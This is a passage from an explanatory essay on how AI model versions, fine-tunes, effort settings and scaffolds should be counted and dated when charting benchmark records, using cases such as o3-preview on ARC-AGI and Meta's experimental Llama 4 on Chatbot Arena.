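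Under an earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a developer's further training of its own model could create a distinct model if it took more than about 3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. This was a third of the amount the draft used to identify a general-purpose model. For the extra duties on the most advanced models, the threshold was about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The final guidelines dropped both thresholds for a developer's own models.

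As a result, a developer could use more computation for reinforcement learning than it had used for pretraining, and the Commission would still count one model. This limitation is becoming more serious for measuring progress. Epoch AI notes that the faster progress since 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and laboratories' growing focus on reinforcement learning.

#### The one-third test for outside companies

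The European Commission has a different rule for a company that modifies someone else's model. The company takes on a provider's duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The threshold is relative because the same amount of further training takes more computation on a larger model. Training a common type of language model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (small pieces of text) processed in training. A fine-tune that updates the whole model has the same P as the original, so P cancels out. The fine-tune therefore exceeds the threshold if it used more than a third as many tokens as the original training.

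One of the Commission's examples is a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.7 × 10²³ operations. Another company would have to train this model on more than 12 trillion further tokens to cross the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may cross it now and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

Much smaller modifications can greatly change a model's scores. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. In Epoch AI's earlier table, Llama 3.3 70B scored 5% on OTIS Mock AIME and DeepSeek's version scored 51%.

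DeepSeek used far less than a third of Meta's training compute, so the result would not count as a new provider's model by the Commission's indicator, though it arguably would under the underlying standard of a significant change in capabilities. A chart of mathematical ability that combined both models into one entry, dated to Meta's release, would either omit the improvement or credit it to the wrong company.

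The one-third test has two further oddities:

- **It can depend on what the modifier knows.** A company that cannot find out or estimate the original's training computation has to use a fixed threshold instead, which for the most advanced models is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the original took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the true one-third threshold is 50 times higher. The same modification could therefore count as significant for a company that doesn't know the figure but not for a company that does.
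- **Small changes can add up.** Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, and each adds 30% to the computation so far. If each compares its work with the model it started from, none of them crosses the threshold. But the last model has had 2.2 times as much training as the first.

The Commission's rules depend on who did the training, which makes sense because the Commission wanted to decide who owes which duties. This is strange for a chart of capabilities, because the result of identical further training can count as a new model or an old one depending on which company did it.

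#### Counting computation only once

Pretraining runs are a much better unit for measuring how much computation developers use. When Epoch AI compared the growth of training computation in China and elsewhere, it removed separately fine-tuned versions of other models to avoid counting the same computation twice. One example is Med-PaLM, a medical version of Google's PaLM.

Suppose that pretraining a model takes 10²⁴ operations and that nine fine-tunes of it take 10²² each, for a total of 1.09 × 10²⁴. If each fine-tune's entry also includes the pretraining, the ten entries add up to about 10²⁵, more than nine times the actual total. Epoch AI's comparison used the ten models with the most training computation at any given time in each group of countries, so one base model and its nine fine-tunes could have filled a group's whole list.

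### Products, generations and Epoch AI's models database

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep national registers of the most advanced models. To reduce paperwork, developers could group their models into families, and would then have to maintain information only for the most capable models on each important measure.

Epoch AI's database of AI models, which is separate from the ECI, combines this idea with a rule that each entry must have a unique name, which identifies it. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, when a family has several sizes, or a training run has several checkpoints, Epoch AI prefers to include the version that took the most computation, but may include others that are notable in their own right.

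The database also has a field for a fine-tuned model's base model. Researchers could use it to group entries by descent, but only 709 of the 3,731 entries name a base model. An empty field may mean that the model is not a fine-tune, or that nobody recorded its base model. Only 260 entries have a figure for fine-tuning computation, so a researcher could apply the Commission's one-third test to at most 7% of the database.

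The exception for notable versions makes records look more common among new models than they are. A model can qualify as notable by being the best of its time on a recognised benchmark, so a smaller member of a family may get an entry because it set a record, while a similar model that set no record is left out. The database works well for following training computation, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how often new models set records.

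Grouping systems by generation hides even larger differences. GPT-4 from March 2023 scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, and GPT-4.1 from April 2025 scored 38%. By major version number, they belong to the same generation, so anyone making a chart with one entry per generation would have to choose between them. They would also have to decide where to put o1 and o3, which have no GPT number.

### When software stays the same

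Software had the same problem long before language models. Microsoft Word went through countless changes in its first 30 years, as the 2014 paper *Software as a Social Artifact* by Wang, Guarino and colleagues points out, but people still think of it as Word. Wang, Guarino and colleagues (2014), in *Towards an Ontology of Software*, examine the idea that code can change while the software remains the same. They distinguish four things that people call software, each with its own conditions for staying the same:

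- **Code** is the exact text of the instructions, so any edit produces new code.
- **A program** stays the same as long as it follows the same specification for how to do its work. A programmer who tidies up the code without changing the method has written new code for the same program.
- **A software system** depends on what the software does from the outside. Replacing a slow method with a faster one gives a new program, but the system can stay the same.
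- **A software product** depends on the needs it is supposed to meet. It can gain new functions and still be the same product.

All four can exist on one computer at the same time, so someone who says Word has changed and someone who says it is still the same product can both be right.

The two ends of this scheme carry over to AI fairly well. A model's weights resemble code, since any change produces a new set, and ChatGPT is a product much as Word is. The middle is harder to apply. Wang and colleagues can identify a program by its specification because a programmer intended it to work in a certain way. But nobody specifies how a language model should reach each answer. Training determines that, and developers often don't understand the result in detail.

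This helps explain why people rely on a model's history. They have no specification to tell them whether a fine-tune is still the same program, but they can at least ask which pretraining run it came from.

### Does the right test depend on the question?

The software example suggests that no single test is always right. What counts as one system depends on what someone wants to know. Epoch AI, for instance, distinguishes systems by name and date when it measures capability, but removes separate fine-tunes when it measures training computation. Both choices are reasonable, because removing fine-tunes from a capability chart could hide large improvements, while keeping them in a chart of computation would count the same pretraining many times.

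| Question | Suitable unit |
|---|---|
| What is the best result anyone can get today? | Full configuration |
| How much computation do developers put into new models? | Pretraining run |
| Has an update made a model better or worse? | Version |
| What does a customer get for a subscription? | Product |

Some units still lead to wrong answers once the question is clear, as the double counting of computation shows. A dataset can also use a unit that doesn't suit its own purpose. Epoch AI wants the ECI to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities, so o3 and o3-pro should arguably share an entry. Epoch AI's rule separates them because it relies on names and dates, which are much easier to check than weights.

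Some questions also require two datasets, which must count systems in the same way. A researcher studying how capability grows with training computation might find three dated versions of a model in one dataset and a single entry for it in the other. Matching all three versions to the same computation figure would make capability appear to have improved without further training. A test can also combine several criteria, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship's rule that two of three parts of a program must be original.

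#### Choosing the unit that looks best

If the right unit depends on the question, people can choose their question to get the answer they want and still give a respectable reason for the choice. A company can count every version to announce many records, or compare generations to announce one enormous leap. Writers can also choose the unit that fits their view of AI progress, counting versions if they think it is smooth or generations if they expect sudden change.

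Suppose each of the five tests has a 5% chance of showing an impressive jump when there was none. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one such false jump would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The real chance would be lower because the tests use overlapping data, but it would still be more than 5% unless the tests always agreed. Choosing among several ways to score and date each entry would raise it again.

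The best answer to this objection is to choose the unit, such as versions or generations, before seeing the scores. Medical researchers do something similar when they register the main outcome of a trial before it begins. A forecaster who predicts a record by the end of next year should say in advance what counts as an entry, which of its scores counts and how to date it. This stops anyone from switching units later because the result looks better.

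Developers can adapt to a fixed definition of a new system once they know it, and the tests that are easiest to apply are also the easiest to manipulate. If every new name counts as a new system, a company can release the same weights under two names and get two entries. A rule based on pretraining runs would be much more expensive to exploit, but outsiders usually can't check whether two systems came from the same run.

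A fixed rule can also become outdated. Few people in 2022 would have thought to write a rule for products that send some questions to one model and some to another. Epoch AI already knew hundreds of scores when it changed its rule for the ECI, which is what the objection warns against. But it applied the new rule to every developer's models, old and new, and this limits how far the change could favour any one company. Publishing the old and new series side by side for a while would be safer still.

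For existing records, we can no longer choose a unit before seeing the scores. The best substitute is to calculate the result with every test that suits the question. If a jump appears whether we count versions, pretraining runs or generations, the choice of unit did not create it. If it appears only when we count generations, the improvement may have arrived in several smaller steps.

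## Product names, model versions and unreleased models

Identifying systems in a dataset by name and release date is reliable only if each name refers to the model that got the score. Often it doesn't, because developers update a model and keep its name, and some have given testers a different model from the one they later released.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

By July 2023, many AI enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse since its launch in March. OpenAI denied having degraded it. ChatGPT users could not easily check, because the name stayed the same and they could not go back to the earlier model. But OpenAI offered developers dated copies of its models, known as snapshots. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used these snapshots to compare the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

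The study's most striking result came from asking ChatGPT whether numbers such as 17077 are prime. *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…* (Confino, 2023, Fortune) reported that its accuracy fell from 98% to 2%. All 500 numbers in the first version of the study were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. In most cases neither version worked out the answer. The March version would list the possible divisors and, without testing them, answer that none divided the number.

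Chen and colleagues then revised their study to include 500 composites of their own. In the revised results, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Their breakdown of GPT-4's answers shows that its measured accuracy depended heavily on which numbers were tested.

| Version of GPT-4 | Correct on primes | Correct on composites | Correct on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
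| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

A test with only composites would have shown GPT-4 improving to a nearly perfect score, even though the June version called almost every number composite. The March version scored 70% on composites in Chen and colleagues' test but nearly always guessed "prime" in Narayanan and Kapoor's, which used harder composites. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are divisible by 2 or 3. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a prime factor below 30.

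The scoring of computer code caused a similar dispute. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code only and counted an answer as correct if it ran without edits. On 50 problems, the score fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, because the June version added formatting that stopped its code from running. With the formatting removed, the June version scored 70%, compared with about 50% for March, so GPT-4 had become better at programming even though it was worse at following the code-only instruction.

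Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study did not show a loss of capability. They argued that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which developers never repeat for the same model, while fine-tuning regularly changes the model's behaviour. This assumption was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now that reinforcement learning after pretraining can greatly improve a model's mathematical ability.

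Even by the original scoring, the June version improved on some tests and got worse on others. On questions that required combining several facts, with GPT-4 working as an agent, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. On a task about counting "happy numbers", a class of whole numbers defined by a simple rule, it fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. A dataset that merged the two versions and kept the higher score on each test would make GPT-4 look better than either version was.

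### What dated identifiers solved

Willison (2023) suggested that the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story" in the dispute over GPT-4. Developers who built software on the model needed to know when it had changed and how. Dated identifiers partly solve this problem, because a tester can request a particular snapshot and other people can see which one was tested. But they help only while the snapshot is available, and in 2023 OpenAI kept each one for just a few months.

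Identifiers also let researchers study how much changes from one version to the next. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite the abstracts of 4,000 scientific papers. They then trained programs to tell the rewrites from the originals while wrongly flagging only 1% of human-written abstracts.

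Programs trained on a developer's earlier versions usually worked on its next one, catching at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors in the study. But they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, whose vocabulary differed most from that of earlier versions. They caught 99.2% for Meta's first Llama 4 model, even though it had a new architecture. These results are about writing style and not ability, but they show that some new versions differ from their predecessors far more than others do.

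Researchers often leave the model identifier out of their papers. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and found that only seven gave a dated snapshot or something equally precise. Others gave a name such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

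A much larger audit found that papers also omit other basic details. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Among those whose full text they could check, only 18.4% stated when the tests were run, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models said whether reasoning was on or off. A dated identifier would not show the reasoning setting, because the same snapshot can run either way.

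When a paper doesn't say when it tested a model, it is harder to tell how far that model was behind the best one available. Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 10.45 ECI points across 12,668 papers, but they often had to estimate the test date. The median gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model with an ECI score. The estimated dates may have exaggerated the larger figure, but authors who report their dates may also be more likely to test good models.

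### The two models called o3

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI, together with the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, announced a model called o3. The puzzles require working out a visual rule from a few examples, and GPT-4o had scored only 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per puzzle.

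Only the lower score qualified for the public leaderboard, which had a limit of $10,000 per run. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, and the run used 33.5 million tokens, so it was within the limit only if a million tokens cost less than about $300. ARC Prize has since revised its estimates twice, using the prices of other OpenAI models, and now puts the two runs at $2,680 and $456,000. In BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop says o3 stayed "labeled as preview" on the leaderboard because its price was uncertain.

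On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released a model named o3 and confirmed that it was not the one ARC Prize had tested in December 2024. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) calls the earlier model o3-preview to distinguish the two, and gives separate results for the released model.

| Model | Setting | Score on the 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
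| o3-preview | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| o3 | Low effort | 41% |
| o3 | Medium effort | 53%, with seven unanswered puzzles marked wrong |
| o3 | High effort | No official score, because it answered only 37 puzzles |

The released o3's best official score was about 23 points below the lower of the preview's scores. With 100 puzzles, each score has a standard error of four to five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if o3 had solved all seven puzzles it left unanswered, it would have scored only 60%.

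At high effort, the released o3 answered 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. That is higher than the preview's 75.7%, but the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier, and ARC Prize warned against reporting the figure. Counting the 63 unanswered puzzles as wrong would give a score of about 30%.

OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC Prize's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model directly on any of them. It had also adapted the released model for chat and given it less computation per question. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the released model was also smaller and had a different architecture. Comparing the two scores therefore can't show how much any one of these differences mattered.

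By May 2025, the record on ARC-AGI-1 depended on which systems counted. If the o3 preview counted, the record was 75.7% within the cost limit. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second edition of the test, omits the preview from its table of top systems. The table lists the released o3 at 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and ARChitects, a system built for ARC Prize's 2024 competition, at 56.0%. The released o3 therefore held the record only if neither the preview nor competition systems counted. ARC Prize had carefully called the model the "strongest publicly available model we've tested".

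Whether the preview counts also affects later records. If it does, neither Grok 4 nor GPT-5 set a record, since both scored below 67%. If it doesn't, Grok 4 has a claim to one, since it beat the released o3 and ARChitects. In December 2025, *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, still used the cost of the preview's 88% score from a year earlier to show how much more efficient GPT-5.2 was.

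Searching for the word "preview" isn't enough to identify unreleased models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses it for unofficial results that may come from incomplete testing. But Google also uses it in product names, so deleting every row marked "preview" would also remove the official result for "Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview" in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

### The Llama 4 model that voters ranked

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a model with that name ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The ranked model's full name was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and it was different from the Maverick that people could download. Meta had disclosed this in fine print. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta described the ranked model as an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality".

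Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Arena then tested the downloadable model. By April 12, that model ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AINews reports that several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better.

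Length and formatting seem to explain only part of the difference between second place and 32nd. When Arena adjusted its scores for them, the experimental model fell just three places, to fifth. Ranks are a crude measure, because many models had very similar scores, and the adjustment may miss other things voters like, such as a friendly tone.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said the uneven quality people were seeing came from services that had not yet set up the new models properly. That could explain why the downloadable Maverick did badly on some websites, but it does not justify crediting Maverick with the second place that another model had earned.

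Arena's experimental entry still showed that Meta could make a model that voters liked very much, which would matter to a rival company or to someone forecasting Meta's next release. But it was misleading for anyone choosing a model to download.

When a model appears on Arena's leaderboard before its release, the developer must now make it public within two weeks of the score's publication. Otherwise, Arena removes the model until it can retest the public version. Arena also removes a model if the released version differs from the one it tested. OpenAI's o3-preview would have failed both requirements, since the public o3 came out almost four months later and was a different model.

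### Products that switch between models

Even when a tester uses the released product, its name may not identify the model that answered. This was true of GPT-5 in ChatGPT and of Iacono's example, Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards could send a request to Claude Opus 4.8.

A product of this kind can improve without any new weights. Suppose it sends half its questions to a model that gets 80% right and half to one that gets 60% right, for an overall score of 70%. If the developer starts sending 70% of questions to the stronger model, the score rises to 74%. This might appear as a record on a chart of products but not on a chart of models, because neither model has changed.

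That calculation assumes that both models receive similar questions, which is unlikely when safeguards route requests. If most flagged requests are about biology, the backup model may have little effect on the overall score but answer much of a biology test. The product's biology score would then mainly measure the backup model.

Iacono proposes the idea of "system distance", which covers changes in everything around a model, including its tools, memory, reasoning effort and routing. Two studies that name the same model can have a large system distance between them. Iacono does not measure system distance. The audit measures only calendar distance, the time between a model's release and the study's appearance. The median was 281 days for the newest model in each study.

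Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is another of Iacono's examples. K3 contains 896 groups of weights, called experts, and uses 16 at a time. Engineers call this routing too, but all the experts belong to one model, whereas a separate model answers when Fable 5 passes a request to Opus 4.8.

To make studies easier to interpret, Iacono recommends reporting the exact model, the test dates, the settings and how the researchers accessed the model. Users can do this only if the product provides the information. Iacono prepared the audit with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in ChatGPT and acknowledges having no record of how ChatGPT routed the requests.

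### Who holds a record set by an unreleased model?

Suppose company A finishes training a model in January and releases it in June, when it scores 80%. Company B finishes in March and releases its model in April, with a score of 78%. If a chart uses release dates, B sets a record in April and A beats it in June. If the chart uses the end of training, A sets the record in January and B never holds it.

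The end of training is the best date to use for when a capability first existed, but companies rarely publish it, and they may train a model further before releasing it. The start of internal use would be more relevant to whether AI helps a company do its own research, but outsiders usually don't know that date either.

Announcements are public and easy to date, but a company can claim a lead by announcing a score long before anyone else can use the model. Using release dates avoids this, and other people can start checking the score from the date on the chart.

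A release can happen in stages or be interrupted. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, before publishing the full weights. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 but had to restore access on July 1 after an interruption. The best score among models that people can currently use needs its own series because, unlike the record, which never falls, it drops whenever a developer withdraws the leading model.

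A leaderboard can list an unreleased model separately from later versions, which keeps its result without attributing it to them. ARC Prize tested a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, estimated its costs from Gemini 3 Pro's prices, and planned another test after the release. A copy of the ARC-AGI-1 chart from March 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize*, has one entry for the preview and another labelled "2/26".

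The main reason to count unreleased models is that they show what AI can already do. o3-preview scored 75.7% in December 2024, while Grok 4 and GPT-5 still scored well below that in August 2025. Someone who followed only released models would have learned at least eight months late that AI could solve three-quarters of these puzzles. A government preparing for dangerous capabilities would need to consider such a result even if the public had no access to the model.

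The case against counting unreleased models is that nobody outside the company can repeat the test. The o3-preview result was relatively well verified, because ARC Prize ran the test itself and published the model's attempts on its public puzzles. But OpenAI chose the two amounts of computation used in the test, and ARC Prize had not tested a version that wasn't trained on ARC puzzles. OpenAI then released a different model, so outside researchers could not test the preview to find out how much that training had helped.

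A company can also withhold a private model's poor results, whereas anyone can test a released model and publish its score. Records from unreleased models therefore have the same bias as the private variants on Arena. ARC Prize now limits this bias by publishing its results for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after the model's public release, whatever a sponsor wants. The rule sets no deadline for models that are never released.

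These objections are much weaker when outsiders can check the result without using the model. If a private model produces a mathematical proof, other people can verify the proof. They still won't know how many attempts the model made or how much human help it had, but they can be confident that the problem has been solved.

The best solution is to keep separate series for released models and all known models, and to record each model's announcement and release dates. o3-preview would have an announcement date but no release date. A chart that listed "o3" at 75.7% on April 16, 2025 would combine o3-preview's score with the release date of a different model, o3. The series for all known models would still be incomplete, since companies don't have to announce every model they build.

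## The same weights with other settings, tools or hardware

The same weights score very differently depending on how a tester runs them, so a dataset that names the right model and date can still be hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-3, the third edition of ARC Prize's test, puts a model into simple games without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two scaffolds. The twelve scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%.

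### Reasoning effort and what it costs

Artificial Analysis tested the same model, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, at five effort levels. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results on the firm's index.

| Effort level | Index score | Text produced over the whole index (million tokens) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
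| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |

The first increases in effort helped far more than the last. At medium effort, Astra wrote 1.8 times as much text as at low and scored nine points more. At max, it wrote 2.1 times as much as at high and gained two points. A task cost $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at max.

GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at max but 52 at medium, the default, so a user who never changes the setting gets the lower-scoring system. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra with both at max, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Comparing the new model at max with the old one at its default would show an improvement of ten points, half of it due to the setting.

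Testers disagree about what to call these variants. One version of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page describes the release as five models, one for each effort level. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies how quickly models lose their share of sales, and it counts effort settings with the same price per token as one product. This makes sense for sales, since a buyer who turns up the effort is buying more tokens from the same weights.

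The extra points from a higher setting are best credited mostly to the budget, but partly to the model, because a model that wasn't trained to use long chains of reasoning well would gain little from a bigger budget. The fairest description of a model is therefore its whole curve of scores against cost. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows this curve by connecting the points for one model's effort levels.

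A list of record scores leaves out improvements in cost. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 57 in November. This was not a record, but it matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost, or roughly 94 cents per task. Even at low effort, GPT-6 Astra had cost more than 94 cents per task, and it scored only 43 at that setting.

One remedy is to look for systems that no other system beats on both score and cost. These systems form the Pareto frontier. When Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points, so it set no record on the index. But it cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1, and all its effort levels were on the frontier.

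The cost per task also depends on the test. At max effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 points at $3.26 per task in the first set of results and 57 points at $6.24 in the second. Its price per token was the same in both, and the results probably differed because Artificial Analysis had changed the tasks in its index. Joining the two series would make it look as if the model had improved and become more expensive, when it hadn't changed.

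A higher effort setting can make a test cheaper. In one of ARC Prize's two scaffolds, GPT-6 Astra cost $23,457 to run with no reasoning and $17,332 at max effort. ARC Prize does not explain why, but a model that reasons longer before each move may waste fewer moves. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit stated on ARC Prize's leaderboard. ARC Prize still described the best score in each scaffold as state of the art, so the limit may be out of date.

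### Several attempts at one question

Testers can also spend more by asking the same question several times. A single-attempt score, often written pass@1, is the average chance that one answer is right. Artificial Analysis makes three attempts at each task in its Coding Agent Index and averages them, which reduces the noise but still measures single attempts. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is much more generous. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

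1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves every task half the time would score 50% by the first method and 87.5% by the second with three attempts. The higher figure fairly describes a system only if the system can tell which attempt was right. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, but most questions have no equivalent check.

A majority vote needs no checker, because the system collects many answers and returns the most common one. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote of five answers will be right 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 will be right 85% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote of 25 will be right only 15% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across several answers.

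As the number of votes grows, the score approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. The model's weights determine that share, so adding votes can bring the score closer to this limit but can't raise the limit itself.

A parallel mode such as GPT-5 Pro might choose among candidate answers by taking a vote or by having a model compare them, and the user usually can't tell which. The gains can be very expensive. ARC Prize's larger run of o3-preview scored about 12 points more than the smaller one but cost about 170 times as much.

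### Leaderboards for models and for pairs

A scaffold can matter more than any of these settings. Some leaderboards rank combinations of a model and a scaffold. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* states that each row is "an agent variant, not a model". In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's scaffold Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code both scored 62. Someone choosing a programming tool can use that result directly, but it doesn't show that the models are equally good, since one company could have the better model and the other the better scaffold.

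Other leaderboards put every model in the same scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. A chart that used the standardised scaffold for one model and Claude Code for its successor could show nearly ten points of progress even if the two models were equally good.

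ARC Prize reports results for GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter scaffold |
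|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Astra achieved that score with the Provider Adapter, but it scored less than two-thirds of the maximum with the Standard scaffold.

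These results also show why credit can't always be divided between the scaffold and the budget. With low effort in the Standard scaffold, the score is 17.5%. Raising the effort to max adds 45.2 points, and changing the scaffold instead adds 80.5. Doing both adds only 81.1 points, far less than the two separate gains combined. The split therefore depends on which change we count first, and neither order is more correct. Effort accounts for 45.2 points and the scaffold for 35.9 if we count effort first, but the scaffold accounts for 80.5 and effort for 0.6 if we count the scaffold first.

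The Provider Adapter gives Astra better access to its own earlier reasoning but no new tools, so it is reasonable to credit most of the 99.9% to the model. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For one maze game, Astra built a route finder, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people it tested had no such tools.

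ARC Prize lists outsiders' scaffolds separately, on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. An entry called Tycho, dated July 29, 2026, scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games for $2,986. That was five weeks before OpenAI released Astra. But Astra's 99.9% came from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so the two scores belong to different series.

### Experiments that cross models with scaffolds

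To separate the model's influence from the scaffold's properly, researchers have to run several models in each of several scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models from three companies in each of three scaffolds. GAIA tests AI assistants with questions, many of which require looking things up and using tools. One scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made a plan and then carried it out. Each model had three attempts at every question.

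Changing only the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points on the harder of the two levels tested, the largest change for any single model. Before running the experiment, Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. At the harder level, however, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured designs.

Older results on SWE-bench Verified suggest instead that scaffolds matter less for better models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. The much newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. But the survey's figures come from different testers, and scaffolds have less room to improve scores that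 are already high. Starace's experiment held the questions and conditions fixed, so it is better evidence, though only for one benchmark.

The scaffold may also change token use more than the score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a test of three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 of the benchmark's tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three. Two of the scaffolds also gave agents a different copy of the program Node from the one the grader used. Thirteen attempts failed as a result, because the grader crashed after an agent rebuilt part of the software.

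Small experiments can exaggerate scaffold effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models in four scaffolds on only 15 customer-service tasks. The largest difference between scaffolds for a single model was 27 percentage points, or four tasks. But when the researchers reran one model-scaffold combination with identical settings, its score rose from 73% to 87%, or two tasks. Half of the largest scaffold effect could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

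Whether the scaffold changes who holds a record depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how well rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The second estimate is very uncertain, plausibly anywhere from almost zero to 0.58. Still, a record on CORE-Bench Hard is probably good evidence of the model's ability, while one on OnlineMind2Web may depend more on the combination of model and scaffold.

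### One model from many providers

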